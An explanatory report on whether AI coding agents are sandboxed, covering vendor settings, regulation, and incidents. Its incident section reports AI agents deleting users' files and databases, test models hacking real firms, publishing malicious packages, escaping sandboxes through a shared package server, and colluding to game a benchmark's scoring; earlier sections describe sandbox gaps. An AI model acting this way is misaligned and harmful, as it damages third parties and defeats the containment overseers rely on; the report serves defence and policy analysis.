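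Once a sandbox policy is in force, Codex refuses to run a command if the operating system cannot enforce that policy. According to Anthropic, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox if a component is missing or the platform is unsupported, much as GitLab's flows did. An administrator has to set `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to make Claude Code exit instead. This setting is separate from the one that turns the sandbox on, so a company could believe it had required sandboxing while some of its computers ran commands without it.

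Claude Code's managed settings can also turn on what Anthropic calls strict sandbox mode, which stops the model from asking to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox. Even then, commands on an exclusion list run outside the sandbox. When an administrator has imposed the sandbox, Claude Code ignores exclusions in a project's own settings files, so a downloaded repository can't exempt its own commands. But exclusions in the developer's personal settings file still apply, and administrators have no setting that locks the list.

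A developer could, for example, exclude `docker` from the sandbox. Excluded commands still go through the normal permission process, and Claude Code keeps some compound commands, such as `cd build && docker compose up`, in the sandbox despite the exclusion. The exception is still large because of the control Docker can give over the machine. Anthropic describes exclusion as a convenience and not a security boundary. An administrator who needs a real ban would have to enforce it outside Claude Code, perhaps by removing Docker or running the whole agent in a virtual machine.

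Even when Claude Code's sandbox is on, other settings can weaken it, so each one needs to be checked. A developer can turn off the sandbox's file restrictions and keep its network rules, unless the managed settings configure the file restrictions in some way or deny access to a credential file. On a Mac, a personal setting can let sandboxed commands send Apple Events, the messages that programs use to control one another. A command could then launch another application outside the sandbox. Anthropic offers these options because ordinary tools sometimes need them.

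GitHub says enterprise settings can require sandboxing and impose policies that developers cannot weaken. It added an enterprise-managed sandbox to Copilot in JetBrains editors on 8 September, a month before the general release (GitHub, 2026). Because these features arrived in one editor at a time, a company that requires sandboxing still has to check which editors and versions its developers use.

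All three products let an administrator require a sandbox, but none requires one for every customer. When a company sets this rule, its developers work under a policy that differs considerably from Codex's ordinary default. Someone working alone is also the administrator, so any requirement would be self-imposed.

### Windows has the weakest coverage

A company that required every coding agent to run in a sandbox would have the most trouble on Windows. Claude Code has no sandbox when run directly on Windows, and it runs commands unconfined. Developers who want a sandbox must run it in WSL2, a Linux environment inside Windows. Cursor also relies on WSL2 for sandboxing. If an administrator set Claude Code to exit when the sandbox is unavailable, developers working directly on Windows could not use it.

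OpenAI built a native Windows sandbox for Codex, and its account shows why others might hesitate to do the same. Wiesen recalls that Codex users on Windows previously had to approve nearly every command or give Codex full access. Windows already had AppContainer, a sandbox for apps whose resource needs are known in advance. Codex runs shells, Git, package managers and whatever else a project requires, so its needs are hard to declare ahead of time. A platform rule that only required developers to use AppContainer would run into this problem.

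OpenAI also considered integrity levels, labels that stop less trusted processes from changing more trusted files. Codex could have run at a low level in a workspace with the same label, but that label would have let every other low-integrity process on the computer write to the user's project.

OpenAI settled on separate local accounts, which require administrator rights to set up. Employees may not have those rights on a work computer. Codex has a fallback that doesn't need them, but its network isolation is weaker and it can't enforce some combinations of file rules. Codex refuses those combinations.

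The Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC) translates a single sandbox policy into the native controls of Windows, macOS or Linux. Copilot's local sandbox uses it. Cornelißen reports that MXC became generally available on Windows 11 on 7 October, under an open-source licence that lets other agent makers adopt it.

An administrator who requires Copilot's sandbox on every computer could still get weaker network protection on Windows. Copilot can force network traffic through a local proxy on macOS and Linux, but on Windows the protection depends on programs respecting their proxy settings. The same weakness led OpenAI to replace its first Windows prototype.

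MXC is also available to developers, but Windows does not require agents to use it. Even Copilot, made by a Microsoft subsidiary, runs unsandboxed until a user or an administrator switches the sandbox on.

### Hosted agents and developer kits

Agents that don't run on the user's computer come closest to having a compulsory sandbox. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex runs in containers that OpenAI manages and has no access to the customer's machine. During an initial setup phase, it can use the network to install the software the project needs. The agent then starts with the network off, unless the customer has enabled it. Codex removes any secrets the customer supplied for setup before the agent starts, so the agent can't leak them.

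Customers can loosen cloud Codex's network rule but cannot remove its container. This is close to a platform owner's requirement, though OpenAI imposes it on its own agent rather than on other developers' software. Users do not necessarily have to accept less, since they can run Codex locally instead.

Developer kits let the customer decide how tightly to confine an agent's code. With OpenAI's Agents API, a service for building agents, a company can connect an environment that it runs itself. OpenAI tells customers to configure that environment's network access and to use separate credentials for different jobs. Code that the agent writes can read the key that connects the environment to OpenAI. That key can do nothing else, but the customer must keep its main application key outside the environment.

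Companies can buy a sandbox or use an open-source one instead of building their own. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) lists several services, including Modal, which uses gVisor, and Google's Agent Sandbox, which isolates agents on the container-management system Kubernetes. Anthropic publishes the software beneath Claude Code's sandbox as an open-source package, which GitLab also uses. A lack of suitable products therefore probably doesn't explain why a company would run an agent unsandboxed on its servers, though it might on a laptop.

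The fact that a control exists is little evidence of how customers use it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) used documentation from four vendors to rate 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting AI systems in use. For 15 of them, the underlying technology was already running in commercial products. A second rater checked seven of the 20, giving five the same rating and two a rating one step away. The mechanisms cover much more than sandboxing, but Ansari's main qualification applies to sandboxes too. The ratings measure whether the technology exists, and the result holds only if the deployer, the company offering a service built on someone else's model, cooperates. When the deployer controls the environment, a vendor can document a sound sandbox that the deployer never turns on.

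### Open-source agents

Rombaut's survey is the clearest source on agents with public code. It covers a fixed version of each of 13 such agents and records how each agent ran the model's commands.

| How the agent isolates its work | Agents |
|---|---|
| No isolation; commands run in the local shell | Gemini CLI, Aider, OpenCode |
| A separate shell process for each command | mini-swe-agent |
| Operating-system sandbox | Codex |
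| Docker container | SWE-agent, OpenHands, DARS-Agent, AutoCodeRover, Prometheus |
| A separate Git history for undoing changes | Cline |
| Edits held in memory | Moatless Tools |
| The model cannot run arbitrary commands | Agentless |

Rombaut concludes that developers have not agreed on an isolation standard for interactive agents, but also lists execution isolation as an area where designs converge. These claims seem contradictory, though the table suggests how both can be partly true. Five agents use Docker, and several of those exist mainly to solve benchmark problems, which don't require access to anyone's everyday files and tools. The designs of interactive agents have much less in common.

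Some of these methods protect against only one kind of harm. Cline's separate Git history can restore a file the agent has damaged, but it can't retrieve a secret the agent has leaked. Aider depends on a person to select the files and review the changes. Gemini CLI used configurable rules to allow a tool call, block it or ask the user. Codex was the only one of the 13 that had a second model score the risk of each tool call from 0 to 100 and block those above 80. It used this in addition to its sandbox.

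The Gemini CLI entry describes how the examined version ran commands, but it does not rule out an optional sandbox or a later change. The survey excludes Claude Code and Cursor because their source code was not available, and its 13 agents are not a random sample. Its counts show the variety of designs but not what share of users have a sandbox.

An agent's sandbox can come from someone other than its maker. In March 2026, for example, NVIDIA announced NemoClaw, which wraps the general-purpose assistant OpenClaw in additional controls. According to Uchibeke, NemoClaw runs the agent in a container-based environment called OpenShell and applies the kinds of control that NVIDIA's security guidance treats as mandatory, covering network destinations, file writes and configuration files. A separate process enforces these controls, so a hijacked agent cannot override them.

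That separation constrains the agent only if the user chooses NemoClaw, because installing OpenClaw alone does not include OpenShell or its rules. Most users may not take that extra step. Uchibeke cites a count of 42,665 OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet, 93.4% of them with conditions that let an outsider bypass authentication. Those are failures of access control, not sandboxing, and the count excludes installations that nobody can reach from outside. Still, people who have not secured access to their installations seem unlikely to add an optional sandbox.

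## Does any law or official guidance require one?

No US federal law specifically requires anyone to sandbox an AI agent. Federal agencies recommend isolation in voluntary guidance, and the main bills before Congress deal mostly with testing, reporting and shutdown. The European Union imposes broader cybersecurity duties that a sandbox could help a company meet. China has restricted the use of one agent, OpenClaw, in state bodies and published advice on isolating it.

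### Advice from six cyber agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six cyber agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The two US agencies are the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which announced the guidance on 1 May (CISA, 2026). The guidance is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies that build or run agents, and it creates no legal duty for any of them.

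The agencies advise organisations to isolate agents "where possible", so that a misbehaving agent does less damage. They recommend dividing systems into segments, keeping high-risk agents in separate domains, and running agents where they cannot write to logs. In one of their scenarios, a company uses an agent to install software patches and gives it write access across the file system. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. An agent without write access to the logs could still install the patch but could not destroy the evidence in them.

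The agencies also recommend testing agents in a sandbox before deploying them. They then suggest introducing agents in phases, with sandboxing as one way to limit what a new agent can do until its operators understand it better. An organisation that followed this advice might relax the sandbox after a few months, whereas a mandate would normally keep it in place. The agencies come closest to a general sandbox recommendation in an appendix of prerequisites, where they tell organisations to build the system's infrastructure in "a secure, sandboxed environment".

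An auditor could check little against that line, because the agencies do not specify what the sandbox should block, how strong it should be or what should happen if it cannot start.

Some of the broader recommendations are harder for a local agent to meet. The agencies say organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, should prevent it from changing its own privileges, and should replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. They also cite outgoing network connections as an example of an action that may need human approval. A coding agent that runs under a developer's account with an open network would conflict with most of these recommendations. A sandbox would be one of the simpler ways to comply, though a company could also use a separate, restricted account.

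The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would rule out many uses of coding agents at companies with confidential source code, even inside a good sandbox. Few companies that already rely on these agents seem likely to follow the advice that strictly.

### The Key Practices for frontier developers

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (16 October 2026) has more technical detail but a narrower audience. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, writes technical standards and guidance for the US government. The ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The agencies say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

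The document calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, following an executive order of 29 September that tells federal agencies to use this term instead of "artificial intelligence" in new official documents. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, the order's definition of SI includes everything that an existing federal statute defines as AI, so the new name did not change which technologies federal law covers. An "SI agent" is therefore an AI agent, and the term does not imply that it outperforms people. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still write "AI".

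The first practice covers technical controls, and several of these amount to a sandbox:

- Operators should limit an agent's access to the information, systems and tools that its task requires.
- They should use single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning an environment that they build for one job and then discard. An agent then can't leave code or messages there for a later run.
- They should limit network access, with a strict allowlist where possible, and send any traffic the agent needs through a monitored gateway.
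- They should restrict communication between agents to intended channels, and look for ways an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored.

The agencies tell operators to assume, when designing these controls, that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They also want people and AI systems to attack the controls before anyone relies on them. Copilot's reliance on proxy settings for network protection on Windows would be hard to justify by that standard.

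According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the practices also call for shutdown policies that cover control failures and monitors that stop working or show signs of tampering. GitLab's original design did roughly the opposite, because it failed open. After an incident, operators should confirm that the allowlist, the shutdown mechanism and other layers work before restarting the agents. National Law Review adds that operators should check whether the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions.

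The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an agent uploads a private key because of planted text, as in the failing-test example, the agencies would treat the upload as instructed by the attacker. The same agent might cause a control incident if it disabled a restriction on its own initiative to finish the job.

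An executive at the security company Mitiga objects in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that this definition leaves out prompt injection. He also objects that the agencies' list of layers to monitor omits identity systems and access tokens, through which deployed agents often act. The omission of prompt injection matters more for detection and reporting than for prevention, since a strict allowlist would block the upload either way.

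The Key Practices could still influence companies that have no duty to follow them. National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed AI reasonably, and the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. These predictions seem most plausible for frontier developers, which the agencies had in mind. A small company that uses a coding agent could reasonably argue that guidance for testing unreleased models is a poor measure of its conduct.

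### NIST's unfinished standards for agents

NIST is also working on standards that may fit ordinary agents better. Federal agencies select protections for their own systems from its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. An "overlay" adapts the catalogue to a particular use. Claw Times reported that in April 2026 NIST was developing one overlay for single agents and another for multi-agent systems, with no firm publication date. If an overlay included isolation, it could have more influence inside government than the Key Practices do, because agencies already build their security programmes around the catalogue.

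On 27 October, NIST published ten principles for managing agents' identities, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, separate from that of the person it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should be logged in a record it can't alter. Decisions about what an agent may do should be kept separate from the agent's own choice of what to attempt.

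These principles cover a risk that a sandbox handles badly. Suppose an agent's allowlist includes a code-hosting service it needs. With a token that has full rights to the user's account, the agent could delete every project there without leaving the sandbox. A token that worked for one project and expired after an hour would limit the loss. An agent that can also run commands would still need a sandbox to protect the user's files.

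NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles. It plans demonstrations, followed by a practice guide with example systems. A group in NIST's AI Consortium may produce more guidance on containment. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the group's subjects include agent capabilities, monitoring and containment. None of this work has yet produced a finished specification for an agent's sandbox.

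### Bills in Congress

Lawmakers proposed several bills after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests in the summer of 2026, but none had become law by early December. Three accounts cover most of the bills' provisions: Sabin's *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) and Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) describes the original FRONTIER Act.

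| Bill | What it would require | Who it would cover | Possible link to isolation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Rogue AI Act | NIST standards for finding, verifying, monitoring and controlling agents | Federal civilian agencies and companies bidding for federal contracts; voluntary for most others | NIST could include isolation in the standards | Announced in September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The ability to stop or shut down a system | Companies with very expensive, high-earning AI systems | Stops an agent after trouble begins | In the House Homeland Security Committee in late November |
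| FRONTIER Act | Risk plans, incident reports and outside review | Mainly frontier developers | A developer could include isolation in its risk plan | Introduced in July; one sponsor has since revised it |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before a model's release | Developers of advanced models | Reviewers could consider containment | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testing, safety standards and liability | Frontier developers | Standards could require isolation, and liability could encourage it | Discussion draft |

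None of these accounts describes a requirement to sandbox agents. The Stop Rogue AI Act comes closest to regulating the organisations that use agents. The bill would give NIST a year to write standards covering secure deployment, continuous checks on agents' actions and tamper-proof logs. Organisations would also keep an inventory of all their agents. CISA would work to ensure that federal civilian agencies applied the standards, and the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. If NIST decided that secure deployment required a sandbox, many suppliers would have a strong reason to use one, even though the bill itself does not require it.

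Representative Josh Gottheimer, one of the sponsors, compared the bill to a driver's licence for every agent, according to IANS. Organisations would be able to find an agent, identify who built it, monitor it and cut off its access. These measures would help a company discover an agent that an employee had installed without permission. But they would mostly work once the agent was running, and an inventory of agents doesn't limit which files they can open.

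The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar limitation. It would direct the Department of Homeland Security to issue rules within 90 days of enactment requiring covered companies to keep the ability to stop their systems. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, and a company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day. In the failing-test example, however, the upload takes only moments, so the attacker would still have the key if the model's developer shut it down an hour later. A sandbox could prevent that theft, though it would be little help if the government wanted to withdraw a dangerous model from every customer at once.

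Very few companies would fall under the Kill Switch Act. It would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and an operator that offers such a system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, where frontier developers have the most reason to contain agents. The Key Practices focus on that setting but are not binding.

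As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would require frontier developers to write plans for managing severe risks, publish information about their models, report incidents and submit to independent review. Companies that only use other firms' AI tools would have the lightest duties. A developer might promise in its risk plan to test agents in isolated environments, and reviewers could then check whether it did. Hashim and colleagues describe the revised version as the least prescriptive of the three main frontier bills, with no binding federal safety standards, so the government would probably not set a minimum strength for that isolation.

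Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would evaluate the models. They could consider how well a developer contains its agents, but approving a model is different from inspecting each program that uses it. An approved model might run in Codex with a sandbox and in an open-source harness without one.

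The draft SAFE AI Act would give the government the most direct control over safety standards. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and a government body could require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". The government might be able to use these powers to write a containment rule, especially for agents that do AI research within a company. Most of the measures would take effect after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt models.

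The draft would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This could encourage sandboxing without requiring it, because developers would save money by preventing harm. But a model's developer often doesn't control the computer where the agent runs. Anthropic, for example, can change the defaults in Claude Code, but it can't install a sandbox in every independent harness that calls its models. It might respond by requiring customers to use a sandbox, or by refusing some of their requests.

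Sabin reports that another proposal, a bill introduced by Senator Mark Warner, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to create independent bodies to vet agent vendors and assess their security practices. These bodies could check whether a vendor's sandbox is on by default and which components it leaves out. The effect of their findings would depend on the standards they used and on what happened to vendors that failed.

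### The European Union's security duties

The European Union's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act both impose binding security duties. Neither requires an execution sandbox by name, but the Cyber Resilience Act could put considerable pressure on makers of local agents to use one.

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in critical infrastructure. Providers must give these systems an appropriate level of cybersecurity, including resilience against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change how the systems behave. Providers must also design the systems so that people can oversee and interrupt them. A sandbox could contribute to the cybersecurity duty, but a provider might meet that duty in other ways. A stop button would help with oversight without confining the agent.

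Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what it is for, so a local coding agent does not qualify merely because it can run commands. A developer could let an agent with full access to a laptop fix tests without triggering these duties. If a company built a recruitment tool around the same agent and used it to rank applicants, the tool would probably count as high-risk, and the company would have to consider what a malicious CV could make the agent do.

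The Act as adopted in 2024 set most high-risk duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The timetable makes little difference to most users of coding agents, because their use falls outside the high-risk categories.

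Since 2 August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties to assess and reduce systemic risks and to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The cybersecurity duty mainly concerns threats such as model theft. A developer could decide that the systemic-risk duty calls for sandboxed testing or safer defaults in its own agent products, but the Act leaves that choice largely to the developer and the regulator.

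The Cyber Resilience Act is more directly relevant to local agents because it covers software and hardware that companies supply commercially in the EU and that can connect to a device or network. That seems to include a coding agent that a company distributes for installation on laptops. The manufacturer must assess the product's cybersecurity risks and, where relevant, supply it in a secure default configuration, protect it against unauthorised access, limit its attack surface and reduce the impact of incidents.

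A sandbox would help with nearly all of these requirements. A company that shipped an agent with its sandbox off by default would need to explain why that configuration was still secure. If it pointed to its approval prompts, a regulator would have to decide whether they were enough for a product that reads untrusted text and can run any command. Developers' habit of approving nearly every prompt would weaken the company's case, as would the existence of competing products that sandbox commands by default.

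Even under a strict reading, the Act would probably not force users to keep a sandbox on, because the duty falls on the manufacturer and users can change a secure default. The Act might therefore move Claude Code and Copilot from the first degree of compulsion to the second, but an employer or platform owner would still have to impose anything stronger.

Most of the Act's requirements apply from 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. This duty would already cover a flaw that attackers were using to escape a commercial agent's sandbox. The Act does not cover open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, so a volunteer could publish an agent with no sandbox. A company that sold a product based on that agent would be responsible for the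 security of its own version.

### China's restrictions and advice

In March 2026, Chinese authorities restricted the use of OpenClaw, an AI agent, on office computers in state bodies. This limits which software employees may install, whereas a sandboxing rule would let them use the agent inside a sandbox. For a government office that handles confidential files, a ban is also easier to check, since an inspector only has to look for the program.

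The industry ministry's vulnerability database published security advice on OpenClaw in the same month. It recommended giving the agent as few privileges as possible and favoured running it in a container or virtual machine. Unlike most of the American bills, the advice addressed how to isolate an agent that people install themselves. It was not binding, so people outside the restricted organisations could still run OpenClaw without a container.

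China's April 2026 rules on AI services that imitate human interaction encourage companies to connect their services to an "AI sandbox security service platform" for innovation and security testing. This makes the platform closer to a regulatory sandbox than to an execution sandbox, despite its name.

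## What harm does a sandbox prevent, and what does it miss?

A working sandbox would probably have stopped most of the reported cases in which a coding agent deleted files outside its project. It would have done less to protect production databases, because the agents that deleted them held working credentials. Evidence from AI companies' own tests in 2026 is mixed. Anthropic's agents reached real organisations through an internet connection that should have been closed, while OpenAI's agents broke out of active sandboxes.

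| Incident | Was a sandbox in force? | Would a correctly configured one have stopped the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 deletes users' files, July 2026 | Mostly not | Probably, if the files were outside the workspace |
| Claude Cowork deletes family photos, early 2026 | Yes, a virtual machine | Only if it also blocked deletion in the shared folder |
| Replit's agent deletes a production database, July 2025 | The agent ran on Replit's servers | Not while the agent could reach the database with full rights |
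| Anthropic's test agents enter real systems, 2026 | Partly; the internet connection was open | Yes |
| OpenAI's test agents enter Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes | Not as OpenAI had designed it; stricter network isolation might have |

### Files deleted on users' own computers

In July 2026, developers complained that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had erased their data. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that tracks AI incidents, logged the reports as *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). One came from the investor Matt Shumer, who lost what he called "almost ALL" of the files on his Mac. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, he acknowledged using full-access mode.

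Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, explained the deletions in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced on 16 July. His team investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions most commonly happened when users had given Codex full access, which removes the sandbox, and had not turned on its automatic reviewer. The model tried to create a temporary folder by changing the setting that stores the home folder's location, then deleted the home folder by mistake.

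Codex's default sandbox should block that mistake, because the home folder is normally outside the workspace. It would not help someone who started Codex in the home folder, because the workspace would then include that whole folder.

Sottiaux's explanation is plausible, but OpenAI has an interest in blaming a mode it advises against, and he did not say how many deletions happened with the sandbox on. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that the problem "almost always" occurs in full-access mode, which is a stronger claim than he made. Most of the affected users had switched off the sandbox, which Codex turns on by default, so the default did not protect their files.

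Claude Code users had similar accidents before its sandbox was widely known. On 21 October 2025, the day after Anthropic announced the sandbox, the developer Mike Wolak reported that Claude Code had run a recursive delete from the top of his Linux file system. Adversa AI, a security company, describes a log with thousands of permission errors for system folders. Linux had stopped his account from deleting those folders, but it did not protect his own files. A sandbox would also have blocked deletions in his home folder.

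That December, Claude Code deleted most of another user's Mac. Willison (2025) quotes the command, which listed three project folders and then the user's home folder. A sandbox limited to the project would have allowed the first three deletions and blocked the last. The same limit would probably have helped a photographer in Greece who asked Google's coding agent, Antigravity, to build a tool for sorting his pictures. The agent deleted everything on his D drive instead of one project folder, according to PiunikaWeb (2025).

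Some deletions happen inside the folder the user has shared. Soon after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, in January 2026, the investor Nick Davidov asked it to organise his wife's desktop. He allowed it to delete only temporary Office files. It deleted 15 years of family photos, between 15,000 and 27,000 files, according to Docker, which sells sandboxes.

The first version of Cowork ran inside a full virtual machine and could access only the folders the user had shared, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. The photos were presumably in one of them. Davidov's limit on what to delete was an instruction to the model, and nothing in the virtual machine enforced it. Cowork can now share a folder in a mode that allows reading and writing but not deletion. That mode would have prevented this deletion, though an agent that can write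 to a folder might still overwrite its files.

A Gemini CLI user lost files in 2025 even though the agent ran no deletion command. Adversa AI reports that the agent, asked to reorganise a folder, gave every file the same name, so each overwrote the previous one and only the last survived. A sandbox would have permitted every step if the old and new locations were both in the workspace. Backups are more useful against this kind of loss, and one of the GPT-5.6 users eWeek mentions recovered his data from a backup.

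These are all individual complaints. They show what kinds of accident a sandbox can prevent, but not how often an unsandboxed agent destroys something, because nobody has published the total number of sessions they came from.

### Databases deleted with valid credentials

In July 2025, according to PiunikaWeb, an agent made by Replit, an online platform for building and hosting software, deleted a production database (the live data behind a working application) without permission. Replit runs its agent on its own servers, so the customer's laptop was never at risk. Tighter limits on files would not have prevented the deletion, because the agent had valid credentials and the database accepted its commands.

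The Brazilian developer Bruno Lemos had a similar loss a year later with GPT-5.6. In a screenshot described by eWeek, the model wrote that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests", which cleared the database's tables. Lemos was using full-access mode, according to it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure*.

Codex's default settings might have prevented this, because they block network access and a production database is usually on another machine. But a developer whose tests need a database would probably have allowed the connection. After that, a sandbox that checks only the destination can't distinguish a query that reads one customer's record from one that erases every record.

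As with a code-hosting service, limiting an agent's credentials protects a database more effectively than sandboxing the agent does. A developer can give the agent a copy of the data, or an account that can read the real database but not change it. Anthropic similarly says that a company can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more broadly than one that can write to production. A sandbox can still stop the agent from reaching the password for an account with more access.

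### Anthropic's tests with an open internet connection

The other two kinds of incident happened in cybersecurity tests, where developers measure a model's skill by asking it to attack something. Anthropic's tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the environment.

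Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July, after a review of 141,006 test runs. In August the company found a fourth, from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with between about 10 and 34 hours of active work:

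- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic later added that it had deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose leaked credentials the model used to get further in.
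- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task.

The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. That is hard to dispute, because the models used an open connection and did not have to break through a barrier. But a rule that only required a sandbox would have made little difference, since Anthropic and Irregular both thought the tests were already isolated. Trying to reach an outside address before each test would probably have exposed the mistake, and Anthropic lists careful validation of internet access among the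 measures that could have prevented the incidents.

Telling the models that they were isolated may also have made matters worse, because they treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic gave this explanation considerable weight in July. By September it had concluded that the models were also discounting evidence that the internet was real, through biased reasoning, and acting recklessly to finish the task. In a simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to real environments, but even the lower rate is far too high for a developer to leave the connection open and rely on the model to avoid harm.

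In a separate incident, Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a UK AI Security Institute test in which the testers had deliberately given it access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A sandbox that allowed the same access would not have stopped these actions, but a narrow allowlist might have, if the test could have worked with one.

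### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents did have to break out of their sandboxes. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) uses that term for the isolated virtual computers in the cloud where the company ran its tests. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could install software from Artifactory, a package server OpenAI hosted internally. Many agents shared the server, which could reach the internet to fetch packages.

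On 8 July 2026, agents began exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the server to reach the public internet. Many were stuck on a test called ExploitGym and looked for another way to pass. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

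Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and linked it to the intrusion a day later. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

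The sandboxes also failed to keep the agents apart. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package server, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. About 700 of those 1,200 agents joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

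These counts are approximate. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. They couldn't read them all themselves, so they used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the analysis. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says its report notes any redaction that was important to its conclusions.

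Whether a sandbox would have prevented the attack if "correctly configured" depends on what "correctly configured" includes. OpenAI had chosen to trust a shared server that turned out to have unknown flaws, whereas in Anthropic's tests a connection was left open by accident. On 9 July, one agent took full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, but OpenAI's outbound network controls still blocked its connection to the internet. The agent then got out through the package server.

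OpenAI later removed that server, closing the route that the agents had taken. It also required a microVM for all work in that research environment and, at first, blocked all outgoing traffic. Those measures might well have stopped the July attack, but they would have removed features that some tests needed, and nobody can show that the agents would not have found another way out. OpenAI concludes that no single control should "ever be assumed to be fully robust".

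People also missed chances to stop the agents. An internal team had seen disallowed internet access in late May. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised the responders that they did not need to stop it. Once a sandbox fails, the damage depends on how quickly somebody notices and acts.

### How far the laboratory evidence applies to laptops

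Developers who ask an agent to fix a test are using it very differently from laboratories that ask one to attack a computer. The laboratories' agents ran without many of the safeguards in released products, and some worked on impossible tasks for many hours. OpenAI and Anthropic have each assessed their own models. OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its incidents unlikely in ordinary use.

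The two settings still have something in common. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model in several of the file-deletion complaints, also took part in the Hugging Face attack, although an unreleased model carried out most of it. Ordinary users also set impossible tasks, usually without knowing it. Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to finish a job.

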